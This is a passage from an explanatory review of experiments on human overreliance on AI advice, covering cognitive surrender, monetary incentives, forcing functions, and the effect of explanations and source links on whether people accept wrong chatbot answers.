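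### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School let people decide whether to ask for advice, whereas the maze and photograph studies always showed it. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered seven questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Most could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification.

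Study 1 had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no chatbot. People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a loss of 14 points (the abstract gives 15). The accuracy figures for people with a chatbot include questions on which they never opened the chat.

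People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without it, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence didn't clearly fall as they saw more wrong answers from it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and let it override both their intuition and their deliberation.

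The data don't fully support the word "override." The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, such as 10 cents for the ball, and people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. Many who followed the chatbot to a wrong answer would probably have reached it without help, and some may have thought of it before asking. Wrong advice raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points, far less than the 80% following rate suggests.

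Participants in Study 1 also got no feedback and had little reason to expect a chatbot to fail on half the questions. If they believed it was right 95% of the time, accepting its answer was sensible given what they knew. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be optimal when the system is statistically better than the person.

**Time pressure.** In Study 2, 485 people could consult a chatbot on every question but one. The experimenters gave 228 of them 30 seconds per question and the others as long as they liked. The time limit didn't make people rely on the chatbot more, although the experimenters had expected it to. People consulted it on 54% of questions without the limit and 50% with it, and those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often (75% and 72%).

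The time limit did make people less accurate, with or without AI. The table shows this effect in Study 2 next to the results of Study 3, in which the experimenters added rewards and feedback. "Frequent users" are people who consulted the chatbot on at least two questions.

| Condition | Right answers on the question without AI | Frequent users, chatbot right | Frequent users, chatbot wrong | Followed wrong advice after consulting |
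|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 57.7% |

Neither explanation of overreliance predicted the flat consultation rate. The rate may have stayed flat because typing a question to a chatbot and reading its reply also take time, so a 30-second limit makes both thinking and consulting harder. Under the same limit, advice that appears by itself, as in the mazes, would become more attractive compared with thinking. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy comes from people who ran out of time.

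When they pooled all three studies, Shaw and Nave did find that time pressure raised the odds that people would surrender to wrong advice rather than successfully correct it. The odds ratio was 3.19, but its interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The breakdown of outcomes suggests that people rejected wrong advice nearly as often with a time limit as without one, but then found the right answer less often. Under time pressure, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the question wrong in 14% of the consultations that gave a wrong answer, about eight percentage points more than without the limit.

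**Rewards with feedback.** Study 3 recruited 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The other group had neither the reward nor the feedback. (The paper gives the first group 238 people and the second 212, but its later figures imply the reverse.)

People with rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of the chatbot. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, and frequent users were 44 points more accurate when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, compared with 50 points without rewards and feedback.

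The experimenters introduced the reward and the feedback together, so we cannot tell how much of this improvement came from money. Under the checking rule, learning about the AI's accuracy could matter far more than the money. Suppose that a person values her time at $12 an hour and that a check corrects 60% of errors. If she believes the chatbot is right 95% of the time, a 20-cent reward justifies less than two seconds of checking. If feedback teaches her that it is right only half the time, the same reward justifies 18 seconds.

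Feedback also teaches people about the questions. Someone who answers 10 cents and learns that she was wrong may start to distrust easy answers. This would explain why accuracy on the question without AI rose by 22 points, more than the 14-point improvement among frequent users whose chatbot was wrong. Testing four groups (neither, reward only, feedback only, and both) would have separated the effects of reward and feedback. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided the problem by giving feedback only during practice.

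Shaw and Nave interpret the remaining errors as a sign that people weren't simply relying on a belief about the chatbot's accuracy, because feedback should have corrected such a belief. But participants had little chance to learn. Each could consult the chatbot on six questions, and it was wrong on about three. Someone who consulted it on half the questions would have received one or two wrong answers, with few questions left after the last one on which to use the feedback.

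In Study 3, Shaw and Nave also asked people how confident they were after each answer. When the chatbot was available, people were no less confident on questions it got wrong than on questions it got right. If they had noticed a conflict and ignored it to save effort, they should have been less sure of the wrong answers. The result therefore favours the dual-process account, in which they noticed no conflict. The evidence is imperfect because the averages include people who answered without consulting the chatbot, and because a person may become confident after reading a persuasive justification and thinking about it.

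Differences between people fit both accounts. Across the three studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on Need for Cognition or on a two-minute test of reasoning ability were less likely to follow them. The link with ability suggests that some people who accepted a wrong answer had checked it but missed the mistake.

### Is AI a third system of thought?

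Shaw and Nave explain their findings with what they call Tri-System Theory. Dual-process theories, they argue, assume that all thinking takes place inside a person's head. They add a *System 3*, which consists of reasoning by an AI outside the brain. It is external, automated, driven by data and dynamic, meaning that it responds to what people ask. People can combine the three systems in several ways:

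| Route | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Keeps reasoning and uses the AI for part of the work, as she might use a calculator |
| Cognitive surrender | Thinks briefly about the problem, then adopts the AI's answer without checking it |
| Autopilot | Passes the problem to the AI and adopts its answer without thinking about the problem at all |
| Mixed routes | Checks the AI's answer before adopting it, for example, or starts to deliberate because the answer is surprising |

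The distinction between offloading and surrender is useful because two people can accept the same answer after very different amounts of thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, adopts the distinction but notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's humanlike features cause surrender.

It is less clear that the theory needs a third system. Systems 1 and 2 are ways of thinking, whereas System 3 is a source of answers. A confident colleague is also an outside source of ready-made answers, but research on advice between people has not usually treated the colleague as a separate system. Someone who receives an answer still has to accept or question it. In Shaw and Nave's scheme, surrender begins with a brief use of System 1 and may end with another, which is very close to how Buçinca and colleagues describe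 people who accept advice intuitively. Shaw and Nave also write that AI changes "the cost–benefit calculus of thinking itself", which is the subject of the effort-cost account.

The main evidence doesn't distinguish the theory from other explanations either. Accuracy rose when the chatbot was right and fell when it was wrong, but this happens whenever people follow some advice and can't perfectly tell good advice from bad. A careful person who checks half of the chatbot's answers would show a weaker version of the pattern. Shaw and Nave call the pattern the behavioural signature of surrender, but its strength measures people's reliance on the chatbot rather than their lack of thought.

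They also classify behaviour by the final answer. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, following its advice counted as surrender (73% of cases) and correcting it counted as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people rejected the advice but still answered wrongly. A person who worked hard on the problem but was persuaded by a bad argument would therefore count as surrendering, and one who ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the problem alone would count as offloading. The experiments do not measure scrutiny separately, for example by recording whether people worked through the problem before they accepted an answer.

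Sherman and Klein (2023) questioned whether evidence could prove De Neys's two-system model wrong. A third system adds to that doubt, because Shaw and Nave describe System 3 as fast or variable in speed and as needing either no effort or a variable amount, which rules out very little.

Wharton Executive Education (2026), in an article for managers, reports the researchers' view that System 3 is as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. That claim is broader than the experiments, which used seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Shaw and Nave list the narrow task among their limitations, and add that a single session can't show whether people learn to catch an AI's mistakes over time.

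### A month's income for a right answer

Rewards of 20 or 50 cents are tiny compared with the stakes of a medical or legal decision. Paying for accuracy also doesn't reliably restore people's caution. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. It concludes that stakes partly determine whether advice informs people's judgement or replaces it. But the experimenters chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect might differ with a normally reliable AI, and they didn't directly measure whether people checked.

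Research without AI has tested much larger rewards. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some answers earned nothing, some could earn a $1.30 bonus, and some could earn $130, more than the students' typical monthly income. Adjusted for prices, the bonuses were equivalent to about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States. The laboratory has a strict rule against deceiving participants, so the students had good reason to believe the bonuses were real.

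Each student first worked on one type of problem for no pay, then on another type for either the small or the large bonus. The problems included the Cognitive Reflection Test, the card puzzle described by Evans and Stanovich, and a test of anchoring. In others, students estimated a probability, such as the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram. If 1% of women have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't, the chance is about 7.8%. Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is.

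The students took longer when the stakes were very high, but they hardly did better. Response times were nearly the same for no pay and a $1.30 bonus, then rose by about 40% for a $130 bonus, which was a month's income. In five of the six tasks, students made about as many errors for $130 as for $1.30. The samples were large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Even with the large bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong.

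The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which scores rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Enke and colleagues suggest that large rewards made people rely less on their first intuition, and that doing so is usually enough to answer that test's questions correctly. On the other problems, people lacked the skill to find the right answer, so extra effort didn't help. Students who spent longer than others at the same rate of pay hardly did better either.

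Economists had expected much larger improvements. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers, a mix of professional experimental economists and Harvard students with graduate-level exposure to the field, to predict the results. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by 25% and the large one to improve it by another 25%.

The results are mixed for the effort-cost account. Effort rose with the reward, as the account predicts, but only slightly for a hundredfold increase. Diminishing returns explain part of this. In the earlier example, where each extra second of checking catches fewer additional errors, the best check takes 11 seconds for a 50-cent stake and 57 seconds for a $50 stake, only about five times as long. The students' 40% increase is still much smaller than that. And since the small bonus didn't lengthen response times at all, the students must have had other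 reasons to try, such as curiosity or pride, that outweighed $1.30.

The Nairobi results also suggest that feedback probably caused most of the 22-point gain in Shaw and Nave's third study. A bonus worth about $23.50 in American terms didn't make the Nairobi students spend any longer on reasoning problems, so 20 cents and a lottery entry probably didn't produce that gain on similar ones. The comparison is rough, because the Nairobi experiment took place in a laboratory and the other online, and people who do paid surveys for a living may respond differently to small sums.

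Money should therefore reduce overreliance more on tasks where careful checking reliably exposes the error, as it does in mazes. Holstein and colleagues mention similar findings from online work without AI, where performance pay improved quality only on tasks where more effort helped. On the mammogram question, a person who spends an extra minute on an AI's wrong answer might only become surer of it, because she would make the same mistake herself.

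The students in Nairobi seem to have known that trying harder didn't guarantee a better answer. At the end, they reported nearly the same confidence however much they could have earned.

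## Why does forcing people to think first reduce overreliance?

Paying people more for right answers gives them more reason to check advice. An interface can instead require them to take a step before accepting it. Doctors used such requirements, called forcing functions, before anyone applied them to AI advice. Some hospitals use checklists, have doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis (a "diagnostic time-out"), or ask them to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies suggesting that these steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases in advance.

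### The meal experiment

To test the idea on AI advice, Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 199 in the analysis. For each photographed meal, participants chose which of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list. They answered two blocks of 13 questions, using a different interface for each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the simulated AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. Participants earned a flat $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each of three batches got another $3.

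One interface had no AI. Two others showed the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, along with four possible replacements and estimates of how well each would do. The three forcing interfaces gave the same suggestion and explanation, but not at once:

- *On demand*: the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
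- *Update*: the participant answered alone, then saw the advice and could change her answer.
- *Wait*: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
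| AI wrong: removed some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: best removal and best replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing people to think first cut overreliance by 16 percentage points. Those who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient, since other mistakes were as common as before. Wrong advice lowered the scores of people with immediate explanations by 41 points compared with working alone, but forcing recovered only 19 of those points. The drop in overreliance is clear only for the choice of which ingredient to remove. On the full decision, the share who copied the AI's mistake fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance.

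Buçinca and colleagues predicted that forcing would improve overall accuracy, but it didn't. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. The averages imply that, on those questions, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter the AI got wrong and lowered it by about five points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by two or three points.

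According to the paper's abstract, people gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages support this only weakly. On five-point scales, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 with immediate explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62. These differences were significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. People did rate the forcing interfaces as more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

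The stronger evidence is that, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the interfaces they trusted and liked least. This is a correlation, and catching the AI's mistakes may have led people to rate those interfaces lower.

### Two readings of the same result

Buçinca and colleagues designed the forcing steps to disrupt quick, intuitive thinking. People caught more errors with these steps, which the researchers take as support for the dual-process account.

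On the effort-cost account, the forcing steps changed how much people gained by accepting the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing could either make the task harder or make relying on the AI take more time and effort. Under their framework, a harder task on its own makes relying *more* attractive, unless the explanation removes the extra work. But a step that uses up the time and effort people would have saved by relying makes it less attractive.

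The checking rule shows how the second version could work. Let *k* be the effort of working out an answer alone. Normally Rosa spends *k* only if she decides to check. If the interface makes her answer first, she spends *k* either way, so it no longer affects her choice between accepting and checking. Her two-minute check wasn't worth making for ten cents, but now she only has to compare her answer with the AI's, which takes a second or two. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, three seconds would be worth spending even if the comparison repaired only half of the AI's errors.

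However, she can't tell from a disagreement alone who is right. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient on about 40% of the questions that the AI got right and 49% of those it got wrong. Over 100 questions, a person's first answer would therefore be wrong against a right suggestion about 45 times, and right against a wrong suggestion about 12 times. Someone who knew only these odds should switch to the AI's answer at every disagreement, but she would then accept every wrong suggestion. Sparing her the extra effort can reduce overreliance only if she can also see which disagreements to take seriously. The explanation may have helped with that, because when the AI was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Someone who already had rice in mind could notice that rice wasn't on its list.

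### What each account predicts for the three designs

Buçinca and colleagues call showing advice only on demand a light form of forcing. On the dual-process account, clicking to see the advice interrupts intuition for a moment at most, though anyone who thinks before clicking has a chance to form a view without being anchored by the advice. The researchers also tried it because people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for. That suggests it could increase acceptance, since people who have asked for a suggestion should be readier to take it even when it is wrong.

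Under the effort-cost account, making people click to see the advice should change little, because a click takes about a second. People should skip the advice on questions they find easy, and click and accept it on questions they find hard, as they would have done anyway. Shaw and Nave's participants, who could also choose when to consult their chatbot, followed 80% of its wrong answers in the first study.

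Hiding the advice could also lower overreliance without making anyone think harder, because people who never open it can't copy its mistakes. Suppose the forcing designs made people ignore the AI on some questions and treat its advice as usual on the rest. To raise their accuracy from 8% to 27% on questions where the advice was wrong, they would have to ignore it 46% of the time, and their accuracy over all questions would then be about 50%. It was actually 57%, with standard errors of two or three points on each average, so people in the forcing designs probably used the advice selectively.

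On both accounts, overreliance should fall most in the update design, where people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. On the dual-process account, a person who has already answered can't anchor her first thought on the suggestion, and if the AI disagrees with her, she can hardly overlook the conflict. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed. On the effort-cost account, she has already made the effort that accepting the suggestion would have saved.

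The effort-cost account implies that people may avoid thinking even when they have to answer first. If nothing depends on the first answer, a person who wants to save effort can pick any ingredient, wait for the advice and copy it. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' bonus experiment did something similar when they chose to solve a problem and then gave the AI's answer. The dual-process account gives no particular reason to expect this, since a person who isn't weighing effort has no motive to look for a way around the task.

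The wait design delays participants by 30 seconds but does not make them think. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that participants would form a guess during the delay and then test the explanation against it. On the effort-cost account, the delay removes the time that quick acceptance would have saved. Participants earned $10 an hour, so 30 seconds are worth about eight cents, and they lose that time whether or not they study the photograph. Thinking still takes effort but no longer takes extra time, so they should do somewhat more of it. The design should have almost no effect on an online worker with another task open in a second window, because she loses very little by waiting.

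More time may make people more sceptical of all advice without making them better judges of it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice and more right advice. They chose how long to take, so the result may partly reflect which questions they found hard. But the meal experiment found similar losses on right advice.

So the two accounts would probably rank the designs in the same order, with *update* first and *on demand* last. The results don't support even that shared ranking, because the three designs did not differ significantly on any measure. The analysis of wrong advice covered 663 decisions across the five interfaces with AI, or about 44 people per interface making three decisions each. With so few decisions, only a large difference between designs would have shown up.

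### The missing effort

Participants agreed with the statement "I found this task difficult" about as much with forcing (2.84 out of 5) as with immediate explanations (2.86), even though the task should feel more difficult if forcing makes people think harder. People without AI gave it 3.66.

This counts against Vasconcelos and colleagues' suggestion that forcing makes the task harder. It counts less against their suggestion that forcing makes relying on the AI more burdensome, since a 30-second wait is tedious but not difficult. It also counts against the dual-process account, because analytical thinking is effortful by definition and forcing is supposed to produce more of it.

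The question may be at fault, because it asked how difficult the task was, not how hard people thought. Grund and colleagues see the same flaw in the usual workload questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, people who found the task more difficult were more likely to remove the right ingredient, which is some sign of effort.

### Withholding part of the explanation

Another way to force people to think is to give them a *partial explanation*, which leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that they have to work out the rest themselves. The two accounts' predictions differ more here than they do for delays. If people miss errors because they never start to analyse, a partial explanation should work better than a full one, which they can skim. If they miss errors because checking is too much work, the full explanation should work better because it leaves them less to do.

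Sander de Jong and co-authors tested partial explanations in 2025, in experiments with 264 and 210 people. People did better with partial explanations than in the baseline condition, but better still with full explanations. This favours the effort-cost account. People evidently used the full explanations without being forced to, and losing part of the explanation hurt them more than the extra thinking helped.

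This test isn't decisive, because a partial explanation both requires more thought and gives less information. A full explanation that people had to work through step by step would separate the two effects. The advantage of partial explanations over the baseline doesn't help to choose between the accounts either, because a partial explanation can both prompt thought and save some of the work of checking.

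These results should also depend on the task. In Bansal's LSAT experiment, full explanations didn't make people more accurate than the AI's answers alone. Leaving out part of the explanation would therefore have done little harm, and forcing people to think first might have helped more.

### Is it just paying attention?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people make decisions with data, described her unease about studies that force people to think first in an April 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. She had noticed similar remedies in several fields: asking people to consider whether a headline is accurate makes them share less misinformation, interrupting them improves their security decisions, and forcing functions reduce overreliance on AI. She was at first disappointed that an interruption was enough.

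She admits that this is partly a prejudice in favour of hard problems and clever solutions, but she also has substantive doubts. Headlines like "small nudge, big effect" leave out people's different reasons for not thinking and their different reactions to being stopped. If a pause is enough to fix a decision, researchers were probably wrong to assume that people were already deliberating. She suspects that the harder cases are those where people do reason deliberately, but from beliefs that steer them automatically. For example, a pause does nothing for a doctor who has thought carefully and is confident in the wrong theory.

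The meal experiment may contain a group of this sort, because forcing did nothing to reduce the mistakes that the AI hadn't suggested.

In what appears to be her own follow-up comment, Hullman proposes a better use for forcing functions. Researchers could use the improvement from a plain interruption to estimate how much overreliance comes from inattention, and as a baseline for judging more elaborate remedies. Otherwise they may credit a new kind of explanation with an improvement that came from stopping people for a moment.

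Buçinca and colleagues forced people to think first so that they would engage with the AI's explanations, but every interface with AI included an explanation. Without a group that was forced to think first and saw only the AI's suggestion, we can't tell whether participants caught errors by reading the explanations or by looking at the photograph again. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments have a similar gap, because no group was made to pause without seeing a route. In large mazes, the highlighted routes probably did more than a pause could, because a few seconds' thought doesn't solve a maze of 2,500 squares.

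One reply to Hullman's post disputes that an interruption is trivial. The writer recalls driving 45 minutes to work and realising in the car park that he had paid no attention to the drive. People rarely interrupt themselves, so an outside prompt may do what they can't easily do alone.

### Forcing people who write with AI

Most later tests of forcing changed the task or the forcing step, so they show how far the meal result extends rather than replicate it. Two used text instead of multiple-choice questions.

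In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people used a language model to write conversations in which a human resources department answers employees' questions. The answers had to match a reference document, and some of the model's drafts contained made-up claims. The researchers tested three forcing steps, one of which had people write their own answer before seeing the model's. Over 272 tasks, the steps improved the quality of the text in general but didn't significantly reduce the harm from made-up claims.

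Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two contradicted each other. Someone choosing which ingredient to remove has to pick one answer, but a writer can keep both, which takes less work than finding out which is right. Leaving the contradiction in place is easier to explain by the effort of resolving it than by a failure to notice it. Participants also used more of the AI's text on tasks without the answer-first step, which the researchers interpret as making up for effort spent earlier. Both observations are tentative because the study had 34 participants.

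The larger experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI showed a step-by-step plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans had a flaw, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through a forcing step if their group had one, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. Accepting a flawed draft counted as overreliance.

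In one forcing exercise, *Assumptions*, people answered quiz questions about what a step of the plan took for granted. In another, *WhatIf*, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Overreliance was lowest with *Assumptions* and highest with *WhatIf*, and only those two groups differed significantly from each other. *Assumptions* therefore didn't differ significantly from the control group, although the abstract says that it "most effectively reduced overreliance". As in the meal experiment, average workload ratings didn't differ between the groups.

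The paper's other analysis, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with its raw figures. *Assumptions* produced the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but in the model it more than halves the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group. The model also makes flawed drafts easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. Both conflicts would disappear if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, *Assumptions* did help compared with no forcing, but the paper presents the model's figures as accuracy.

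The control group faced some forcing too, since everyone had to rate the plan before going on and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. This may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The forcing steps also came after people had seen the AI's plan and draft, so they could not prevent anchoring the way answering first can.

Even so, the *WhatIf* result counts against the simplest dual-process explanation, that any interruption is enough to trigger analytical thinking. If that were true, both steps should have lowered overreliance. *Assumptions* may have made flaws easier to find because it gave people specific claims to compare with the plan, while *WhatIf* left them to think of a problem themselves.

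Interviews with 12 other people show that the forcing steps did make people look at parts of the plan they had skipped, and often sent them back to the source document. Five of the 12 had begun with the draft and paid less attention to the plan. *Engaging with AI* (2025) similarly reports that in a study of high-stakes decisions, reflective questions led people to question the AI's reasoning, but they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

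## Which interface designs does each explanation favour, and what have tests of them found?

The dual-process account favours designs that interrupt people or make errors hard to miss. The effort-cost account favours designs that make checking quicker or give people more to gain from it. The table lists seven designs, what each account predicts for them, and what experiments have found.

| Design | Dual-process account | Effort-cost account | What tests found |
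|---|---|---|---|
| Easily checked explanation | Helps only if the error catches the eye; otherwise it may add to trust | Helps when it makes checking much quicker than doing the task | Large drop in overreliance in large mazes; no clear drop when the explanation was hard to use |
| Forcing step | Helps, most of all when people answer first | Helps if the step uses up the effort that accepting would save | Less overreliance in the meal experiment, but no gain in overall accuracy |
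| Reward for accuracy | Little effect, unless it makes people more watchful | More checking, up to the limit of people's skill | Moderate drop in mazes; little gain on hard reasoning problems |
| Source link | May raise acceptance, as a sign of competence | Little effect if reading the source takes long | Somewhat fewer wrong answers accepted, though most people never opened a link |
| Mark of uncertainty | Interrupts quick acceptance | Moves checking towards the marked answers | Less reliance on marked answers, whether right or wrong |
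| General warning | A brief interruption that people learn to ignore | Almost no effect, since checking takes as long as before | Weak and mixed |
| AI that declines when unsure | Fewer wrong answers to accept by reflex | Fewer wrong answers, but less reason to check the rest | More acceptance of good advice among people who feel expert, and probably less among others |

Most of the evidence on explanations, forcing steps and rewards comes from tasks where participants can find the AI's error without leaving the screen. Chatbots, however, give wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and checking an answer usually means opening another page, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the answer.

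A chatbot's design can change how long an answer takes to check (*c*), how accurate the user believes the chatbot is (*p*), or her sense that a particular answer needs checking. The checking rule includes only the first two, because it assumes that people always consider whether to check. The dual-process account depends mainly on the third.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. Follow-up questions rarely helped. When people tried the same tasks again with suggested prompts, they gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Over both rounds, people reached a right answer 11 times despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in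 seven of those cases they had checked a source.

The main experiment had 308 participants. Each answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered each question once and was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants got a fixed fee and no feedback.

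| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 67% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 83% | 78% | 48% | 72% |
| Links | 68% | 73% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 77% | 80% | 52% | 74% |

The last column assumes that making Theta more accurate would not change how often people accept its right answers or how often they accept its wrong ones. If so, links alone are the best choice only when Theta is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, people do better with an explanation as well as links, because the extra right answers they accept outnumber the extra wrong ones.

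The acceptance rates for wrong answers overstate Theta's influence, because the experimenters chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly without help. On a question with two options, more than half of people would have picked the wrong one anyway, so Theta's advice accounts for less than 30 of the 78 points in the first row.

Explanations made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at judging it. When an explanation came without links, participants rated the justification for right and wrong answers almost identically (5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale). They were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Participants couldn't check the claims in Theta's explanations on the page, so the explanations did little to shorten the check. They mainly made people more confident that the answer was right, or made them feel that the matter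 was settled.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People accepted the answers with these explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for answers with consistent explanations. The experimenters did not plant the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

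The 70% is hard to explain with the effort-cost account, because comparing 64 with 83 takes a second and even a small benefit would justify it. The result could still fit that account if people skipped the paragraph because they expected nothing useful in it. If they did read it, they saw two numbers that contradicted the answer and noticed nothing wrong, as the dual-process account would predict.

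Links reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When links were available, people opened at least one about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, they were right 37% of the time after opening a link and 24% of the time without opening one, compared with 20% when the answer had no links. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from occasions when people opened no links. Some people may have learned something from the web addresses, or distrusted answers without links, as 29 participants said they did.

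People took longer on tasks when links to sources were present, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the sources may have encouraged slow, analytical thinking. But almost all the extra time came from people who opened the links. Tasks took 2.11 minutes when people clicked a link, 1.08 minutes when they didn't, and an average of about 1.02 minutes when there were no links. If links made the other participants more thoughtful, it took them only a few extra seconds.

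### A source that takes 40 seconds to read

Suppose Rosa asks a chatbot a question worth 50 cents to her. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a link below its answer leads to a page that takes 40 seconds to open and read. At $12 an hour, those 40 seconds are worth 13.3 cents. If reading the page repairs 90% of errors, the check gains her

0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents,

so she should leave the link alone. She should open it only if a right answer is worth more than 74 cents. Several changes to the design would alter the result:

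| Change | Gain from checking | Cost of checking | Should she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 cents | 13.3 cents | No |
| The relevant passage appears beside the answer and takes 10 seconds to read | 9 cents | 3.3 cents | Yes |
| The chatbot marks the answer as doubtful, and she now thinks it is 60% likely to be right | 18 cents | 13.3 cents | Yes |
| A right answer is worth $1 | 18 cents | 13.3 cents | Yes |
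| The link itself convinces her that the answer is 95% likely to be right | 2.3 cents | 13.3 cents | No, even less than before |

The 90% repair rate may be far too high. In Kim's experiment the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, yet people who opened one still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. They avoided only about one error in six compared with people who didn't click. That fraction is a rough estimate of *q*, because people chose when to click and those who clicked may have differed in other ways. If the repair rate were one in six, a 40-second source would be worth opening only if a right answer were worth about $4 or more.

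On the dual-process account, Rosa reads a fluent answer, sees a link beneath it and moves on. The link makes the answer feel more reliable because it looks like a sign of care. Cutting the reading time from 40 seconds to 10 makes no difference if the page is still behind a link, because she never considers opening it. Raising the value of the answer to $1 helps only if it makes her more watchful in general. Putting the passage beside the answer helps because she may see the contradiction without having decided to look for it, which is not the reason given in the table.

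### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could click to reveal two evidence documents without leaving the page. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw only the verdict and the certainty. Another also saw written reasons for the verdict, and a third saw written reasons for the AI's degree of certainty.

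Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. People followed 36% of its wrong verdicts and 73% of its right ones. Written explanations made no significant difference to either figure, but they made people less likely to open every document. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% in the group without them.

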